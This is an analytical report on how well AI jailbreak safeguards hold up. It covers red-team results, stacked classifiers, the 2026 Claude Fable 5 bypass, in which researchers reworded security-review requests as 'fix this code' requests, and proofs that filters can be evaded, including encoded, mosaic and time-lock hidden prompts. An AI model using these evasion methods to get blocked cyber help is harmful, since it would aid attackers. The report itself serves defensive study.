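FAR.AI used these tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can easily find an attack of this kind that reliably gets dangerous help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every weakness FAR.AI found is to a known class of attack that already has a defence. Claude's and GPT's scores make this plausible, but only for fixed attacks.

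### What expert attackers still find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests with experts who adapt their attacks. Xander Davies, who leads this work, said in his FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although safeguards had made this significantly harder.

AISI's results on OpenAI's models are a useful check on the leaderboard because FAR.AI tested the same models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

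The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's most robust yet. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing the card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. A few days after the launch, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found nothing.

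OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model after those mitigations, which may explain part of the difference. Skill probably explains more of it, since AISI's experts could study how the safeguards responded and change their approach, while FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the model's responses. Testers who work with a developer may also know more about the safeguards than outsiders do.

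There is no clear trend in the published hours needed for a jailbreak. In Anthropic's bounty programme, universal jailbreaks of the old classifiers took an average of 27 hours, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities then took an average of 33 hours on the version with two classifiers in sequence, and the only one found on the final version took 30. The participants reported these hours themselves. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 came from specialists working on a different subject, so the difference in hours doesn't measure the relative strength of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

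Automated attacks on such classifiers have also succeeded. AISI announced one against the best-defended systems in February 2026, and experts using automated tools broke an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers.

Developers still fix the jailbreaks that testers find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work and has trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. These are OpenAI's own results, and the overview gives no testing hours or success rates. So even a developer with broad classifiers patches individual attacks, although the remaining ones take much more work to find than a DAN prompt did.

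AISI has proposed using test results like these to model how far safeguards deter real misuse. A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to bypass would stop a curious teenager but not an intelligence service. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

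### Whether stacked filters fail together

FAR.AI recommends combining filters on the input and output with monitors that read the model's reasoning and its activations. The idea is that an attack has to get past all of them. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is

10% × (the share of those that the second filter also misses).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both. If their mistakes are identical, 10% still get through and the second filter adds no protection.

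Anthropic's classifiers fall in between. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme, the safety-trained model without classifiers gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past both the model's training and the input classifier.

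How well filters work together depends on what kind they are. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The scores of two separate classifiers were more similar to each other than to the probe's, even though all three were trained on similar data. Adding the probe to a small classifier improved security much more than adding another classifier did, and it took almost no extra compute. The probe helps more because it works from a different input than the text, so it is less likely to miss the same disguised requests as the classifier.

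The layers can only differ so much. Anthropic's classifiers are all trained from a constitution, so a dangerous subject missing from it would probably get past every one of them. The programming error in the first bounty programme was a different kind of shared weakness, because it would have let some text through however good the classifier was.

An attacker can also search for prompts that get past every layer. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of filters that cut a standard attack's success rate to 0% on a set of extremely harmful requests. An attack designed for layered defences raised it to 71%. Their filters were much smaller than the commercial ones, but they also refused 15% of harmless requests, a setting that favoured the defender. There are also proofs that, under certain assumptions, some harmful prompt always gets past a filter.

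## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and its patch, June to July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around them, the US government had restricted access to the model, and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. This patch is a useful test case because Anthropic published its success rate and acknowledged a drawback, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

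### From release to return

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra safeguards meant to make that model safe for the public. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

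On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and it wouldn't discuss the calls with Axios.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the written order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison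 (2026) had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 pm.

The order was an export control, a rule that usually limits which goods and technologies can go abroad. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on 26 June by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. That same day, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

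### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, two of which it calls dual use because attackers and defenders both need them.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
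| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

The safety margin is mostly in the third row. Anthropic sets the classifier's boundary below the point where requests become dangerous, among requests that are probably harmless, so that most errors happen there. If the boundary were exactly at that point, every small error would let a dangerous request through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic expected Fable 5's unusually wide margin to frustrate users.

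The margin also affects how much a jailbreak is worth. Anthropic distinguishes three degrees:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer lies within the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic also counts some ambiguous requests here.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them.

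On 30 June Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor category.

Anthropic can move the boundary in either direction. It has since changed its separate biology classifier, which it says now blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories is hard for a classifier to apply because it depends on what other companies' models can do. A programmer who pastes in a file and asks for repairs often doesn't know what is wrong with it, so a classifier can't determine from the request whether the file contains a common mistake or a flaw that only Fable 5 would find.

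### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

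The rewording worked because a model has to find a flaw to repair it. A good test of the repair also has to try whatever the flaw allowed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Moussouris said someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates an attack. Anthropic says that in one case the model itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

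Fable 5 refused the direct request but gave the researchers much of the same information when they reworded it. Moussouris still denies that this was a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are everyday work for defenders. The technique resembles the past-tense rewrites that worked on GPT-4o, but far more honest users ask a model to fix their code than ask how people used to make bombs.

Anthropic has used a stricter definition. When another researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must both get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's technique meets the first condition, and the main dispute was over whether it also meets the second.

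### How serious it was

In its defence, Anthropic reports that many of the less capable models it gave the same task, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from less capable models.

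Anthropic's account changed slightly. On the day of the order, it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. It also argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nearly all new frontier model releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses.

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic about the report. According to Fortune (2026), she thought the technique was easy but that Fable 5 was worth more to defenders than the technique was to attackers. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her assessment is the best outside evidence available, but she is one expert, and the company under investigation chose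 her.

Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that they hadn't read the report, so their signatures show how much defenders value these models but don't establish what Amazon found.

Officials spoke more about Anthropic's behavior than about the technical evidence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said of Anthropic, "they were overly confident". An administration official said other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the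 bar that Mythos had set.

The government may also have had evidence beyond Amazon's. According to a summary in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, officials told WIRED that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found ways to disable Fable 5's guardrails. If the NSA's methods unblocked more than Amazon's did, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't cover those methods.

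The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while the officials seem to have worried more about what else an attacker could get from the Mythos model once past the filters. That worry is reasonable, but a filter with a wide margin should fail first on borderline requests like these, so this failure is only weak evidence that it would also fail on a request for ransomware.

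Some people doubted that security was the real motive. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had been openly hostile toward Anthropic and had weakened export controls elsewhere, according to CyberScoop.

### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

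This is a good result on the easiest test of a defence, which is whether the original attack now fails. It would be more informative if Anthropic had said how many attempts it made and how much they differed. Blocking the request across a thousand different programs and many wordings would show that the classifier had learned something general, whereas blocking the same prompt on the same files a thousand times would show only that it is consistent.

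The figure is therefore weak evidence about variants. Retrained filters did well against close variants in *Rapid Response*, so simple rewordings of Amazon's request will probably fail too. But *The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that a patient attacker will find some wording that works. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

Independent tests don't fill the gap:

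- The US government's CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agrees that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the verdict but also attributes it to Anthropic. Since it covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the patch added.
- FAR.AI's July tests, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, counted only universal jailbreaks. A technique that unblocks only code repair would almost certainly have counted as a failure, with or without the patch.
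- Franco tested Fable 5 without the product's filters, so his results don't measure the new classifier.
- Gray Swan's tracker of December 2026 covers a later model, Fable 5.2. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports, but that is a different subject.

The last three of these tests didn't try rewordings of Amazon's request.

There is better evidence that skilled attackers could beat the original safeguards. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal one. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on requests to repair code to stop other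 kinds of attack.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the patch can achieve. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and produced the same exploit, so a user whose request the new classifier blocks may get the same answer from the weaker model. The patch matters only for code with flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Those are the dangerous cases, but Amazon's report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, didn't contain any.

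### What the patch cost

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but it didn't say how much more often. Users had already complained about the first version.

Even a small increase matters because nearly everyone who asks a model to fix code is honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 requests, it will block about 101, and all but one of those will be harmless. These rates are invented, but some imbalance like this is unavoidable when attackers are rare.

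In June, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this is exactly what happened. She is most concerned about organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5, because the patch sends some of their defensive work to a weaker model while attackers can use foreign and open models.

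She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, since it apparently did. Her argument is stronger as a claim about the whole class. The bypass worked because repairing code reveals what was wrong with it, and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign, can reveal flaws in the same way. To close the class, Anthropic would have to stop Fable 5 from repairing any flaw that the user hadn't already identified, and few programmers would want such a model. Anthropic isn't trying to do this, and says it doesn't expect its safeguards to block all low-risk defensive work.

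The fix for past-tense jailbreaks in GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same drawback, but the paper on it reports both the benefit and the drawback. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the two for Fable 5.

OpenAI left ChatGPT running while it fixed ZombieAgent, so attackers could have used the flaw throughout. The Fable 5 shutdown prevented anyone from using Amazon's technique on the model while Anthropic worked on the new classifier, but it also blocked every other use of the model. Few developers would choose to patch this way for a bypass they considered minor.

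### The draft severity scale

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software engineers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate ordinary flaws, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI wasn't in the first group and suggested this might show how little OpenAI and Anthropic trust each other.

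Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

The table applies the axes to Amazon's bypass. The first entry follows from Anthropic's tests, and the other three are rough estimates from the public descriptions.

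| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks it works on | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Moderate, because the prompt is simple but the later steps are manual |
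| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Very high, because any programmer might type it |

Under the draft rules, a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however high it would have scored on the other three axes. This makes sense if the zero is right, because even an easy, well-known jailbreak gives an attacker very little if what it produces is freely available elsewhere.

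Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. If the model did the same thing today, the jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can't go below it, but they can assign a higher level if they think the rubric understates the danger, for example because a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

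### Who supplies the zero

The whole score for Amazon's bypass depends on its first entry, and Anthropic supplied the evidence for that entry. The company chose the models, ran the tests and reported the results when a serious finding could have kept its newest product off the market. Moussouris also thinks other frontier models would find the same bugs, which makes the result more credible, but she didn't say she had repeated the tests.

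A more basic problem is that Amazon's researchers used code with catalogued flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. This is a sensible way to check whether a filter works, because the right answers are known, but a poor way to measure capability gain. If Haiku 4.5 can find these flaws, they can't show whether Fable 5 would have found harder ones that other models miss.

The zero is therefore a fair score for Amazon's demonstration but not necessarily for the technique it used. To score the technique, someone would have to use it on the original version of Fable 5 with code containing flaws that only a model of Mythos's ability can find. If Fable 5 found and explained them, the capability gain would be well above zero. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in the report.

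The baseline also changes for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every bypass of Fable 5 becomes less severe. This makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, since an attacker would use the other model. It is less reassuring to a government, because each company could cite its competitors as the reason its own jailbreaks score low.

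Outside researchers could check more of these claims if they had good ways to report what they find. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that leading developers need effective reporting channels because safeguards need extensive testing after release as well as before.

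### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 scale closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, was involved but couldn't confirm this. Like the draft, the Forum's scale has four scores. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Each score runs from zero to three, and their sum gives a rating from low to critical.

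Capability gain again matters most, and it limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum gives a jailbreak the top score of three if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and a zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. For example, using a jailbroken model to knock a website offline with a flood of traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would get a zero here too.

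The Forum says developers should deal with a jailbreak rated zero through ordinary policies and security practice, and that the rating doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

Both scales measure how much a bypass unlocks and how easily attackers can use it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need such a scale to decide what to deal with first, because nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks. That is a good reason to have one, but the rating doesn't depend on whether anyone has closed the class. Two jailbreaks can get the same score even if a developer can remove the cause of one but only block known wordings of the other.

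Anthropic's draft comes closest to this distinction where it allows a higher score for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Moussouris's description of Amazon's technique fits this provision fairly well, although she considers the technique harmless.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack along with its variants, and try the attack on models from across the industry. In the Fable 5 case, this procedure would have given the government its own figure for capability gain and some evidence on whether the new classifier stopped more than the technique in Amazon's report.

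## Proofs that some harmful prompt always gets through

Attackers have found ways around many patches, but this doesn't show that a better patch is impossible. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that there will always be a harmful prompt that works.

Any sound proof that some harmful prompt always gets through must assume that the system stays useful, or at least that it can still produce the forbidden output. Otherwise, a chatbot that ignores its input and never answers would be a counterexample, because no prompt can jailbreak it. Identifying this assumption in each proof is useful because the theorem doesn't apply to a system whose developer gives it up.

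### A behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. If P(s) is the probability that the model writes text s, then

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s),

where P₋ is the bad source, P₊ is the good one, and α is the bad source's share before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem applies whenever α is above zero.

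A prompt changes the shares. If it reads like something the bad source would write and the good one wouldn't, the continuation is more likely to come from the bad source. By Bayes' rule, the odds of bad to good after a prompt s are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources never become alike, so that each sentence drawn from the bad source raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and they eventually overwhelm any positive α. A prompt of

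(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source, with ε measuring the remaining difference.

Suppose α is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, the low end of the range the team estimated for Meta's Llama models. The formula then gives an attack length of about five sentences. If better training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. Placing an instruction to behave well before the conversation also lengthens the attack, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's refusals during a conversation have a similar effect. In theory, a strict limit on prompt length could therefore protect a model.

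The team tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, now a very old model. They retrained a copy to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with text from the copy. The original became disagreeable after roughly three sentences. This result matches the theory well, but disagreeable remarks are very different from weapons instructions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the silent chatbot, whose α is zero, or to any other model that has completely lost the behaviour. The abstract states the result for any behaviour with some probability of appearing, but a nonzero probability isn't enough. If a model wrote a harmful sentence at random once in a billion times, whatever the prompt, no prompt could raise that probability. The proof also requires a bad source that stays bad after every prompt. This is plausible because real models adapt to the text before them, but Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such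 a source from a model, so they used retrained copies instead.

The theorem also assumes that the system always returns an answer. One version covers a system that writes n answers and returns the best one, which lengthens the attack by only ln(n)/β sentences. That version doesn't cover a filter that can withhold all n answers.

### Judging what a program or a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters in *LLM Censorship*, starting with filters for programs, since a model may write malware. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If harmlessness is such a property, no filter can judge every program correctly. The silent system falls under the exception, because a filter that forbids every program has nothing to decide. Glukhov and colleagues also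 concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the argument to agents. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless tool and, if the tool ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. The agent is safe only if the tool never finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. With limited memory and time, the question is computable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow.

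These results show that a gatekeeper must either risk approving a dangerous program or fail to approve a safe one. They don't prove that something dangerous must get through. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that approves a program only if it has checkable evidence that the program will never take a forbidden action. Suppose a program searches for evidence of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes can't approve this program. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program never takes the forbidden action and is safe but unapproved.

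A filter can therefore block every dangerous program, but the theorem implies that it will also block some safe ones, which are false positives. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, admits only extension programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

Glukhov and colleagues have a separate argument for ordinary text, which holds for prompts and answers of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code, that the user may be able to decode it, and that the filter has no information about which code the user has. For any answer the filter might permit, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. If the filter must also block forbidden texts in code, it has to block every answer. The filter must therefore permit everything or nothing, and permitting nothing gives the silent system.

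This standard is very strict because the filter has to block answers for what they could conceivably encode. The theorem also covers only filters that check the answer alone, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which checks the question too.

A filter that reads whole conversations, but only one at a time, can't detect what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. The attacker asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles the harmful whole elsewhere.

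In the extreme case, a system has just two permitted answers, and the attacker uses them to obtain a forbidden text one bit at a time. The choice among web addresses in ChatGPT's link rules leaks information in the same way. The leak stops only when a single answer is permitted, which makes the system as useless as the silent one. With two answers, however, a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests, which a company could notice.

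### Filters with less time than the model

Encoded text often looks like gibberish, which a filter could block. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can in principle hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks entirely innocent.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. The sender multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and chooses a number r. To open the message, the recipient must square r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps without the primes, even with many computers. The sender, who knows the primes, can instead find the remainder e when 2^t is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), then compute r^e, again keeping only the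 remainder after dividing by n.

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. The recipient squares 2 ten times, taking the remainder after division by 33 each time, and gets 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use much larger values of p, q and t.

The attack in the proof then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
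2. A text generator normally picks its words partly at random. The attacker has it write an innocent prompt using these bits for the random choices.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

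The theorem states that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which this works. It doesn't show that any commercial model is vulnerable in this way, because the proof constructs a model that looks for hidden messages and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as that of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. In two further versions, the attacker uses a secret or public key that belongs to the model, and no filter can detect the request in a realistic amount of time.

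The paper assumes that the filter is useful, meaning that it accepts innocent prompts with high probability. Otherwise, a filter could block every harmful prompt by rejecting everything. The paper also assumes that innocent prompts are varied, so its proof doesn't cover a system that accepts only a short list of fixed questions. Glukhov and colleagues had proposed a similar system, with a set of approved templates that a developer could check exhaustively. They admit that its strictest form makes the model little more than a lookup table.

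Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check the model's answers, including filters that take longer to run than the model. The theorem assumes that the harm in the answer is hard to recognise, and the proof uses a puzzle to hide it. This makes the theorem less relevant to the usual jailbreak, because an attacker who wants weapons instructions needs an answer that a person can read and follow.

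They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The argument doesn't cover activation probes, which might detect a hidden request after the model has done the slow computation needed to decode it, though nobody has proved that they would.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he published a proof in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it.

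Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a manuscript from December 2025, sets out the mathematics. It starts from the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which is about how short a program can be:

1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints x", where x is a forbidden prompt.
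2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true for all but finitely many x.
3. Suppose some checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all possible proofs and print the first x for which it found one.
4. That program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log2 n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
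5. It would print a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove such a statement.

Chaitin's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print x, and a filter can block x without any proof about those lengths. For example, a crude filter can block every prompt containing the word "bomb".

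The theorem also holds for the silent system, which blocks every prompt, because that system can't prove the statement in step 1 either. Yet no prompt gets past it. The manuscript's definition of alignment requires usefulness, meaning that acceptable prompts must go through, but the proof never uses that requirement. The manuscript also defines forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks, so the x in the argument is a prompt that the policy already blocks.

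A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The manuscript counts the checker's failure to prove that statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker shouldn't prove a false statement.

The conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Vassilev also argues that language offers unlimited ways to hide an intention, while any policy has a finite number of rules. This argument is more persuasive than the analogy with Gödel, but it isn't a proof, since a single broad rule can cover infinitely many wordings.

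Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, warned that some theorems in this field are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions that limit their use. They still concluded that such results rule out complete guarantees of security. Pérez-Acle likewise says that his own theorems concern the worst case and give no probability of harm.

### The price of finding the prompt

A valid proof that a jailbreak exists may be of little use to an attacker. Every file encrypted with 128-bit encryption has a key that opens it, but people trust the encryption because finding the key by trial would take far too long. A blind search for a jailbreak would be hopeless too, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. The theorems differ in how much they help an attacker narrow the search.

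| Argument | What exists | What an attacker would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf and colleagues | A harmful prompt of a few sentences | A source of similar bad text, such as a retrained copy of the model |
| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | A permitted answer that encodes a forbidden one | A model that applies the code reliably and a filter that misses the instructions |
| Glukhov and colleagues, mosaics | Harmless parts of a harmful whole | Knowledge of how the parts fit together |
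| Ball and colleagues | Prompts that a faster filter can't tell from innocent ones | A model that decodes and obeys hidden requests |
| Vassilev | True statements about prompts that no checker can prove | The proof offers no method |

Wolf and colleagues come closest to a practical method for finding such prompts. They also prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad source will work, given a further assumption about how similar the two sources are. But attackers can't sample from that source in a closed commercial model, and text from another model may not work as well.

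In the mosaic case, knowing how to combine the pieces may be the hardest part. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who can get only single letters from a model must already know the forbidden text to put them in order.

Pérez-Acle measured how often his theorem matters for programs not designed to cause trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. The programs that defeat every fast test are written deliberately, so the result is less reassuring about jailbreaks than about accidents, because attackers write prompts specifically to get past safeguards.

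None of these proofs shows how much effort a jailbreak takes, so researchers have to measure it, as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute have done.

Vassilev's practical advice, as Help Net Security reports it, also aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that teams keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not his theorem holds. In the manuscript, Vassilev says only that updating "may be effective", because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

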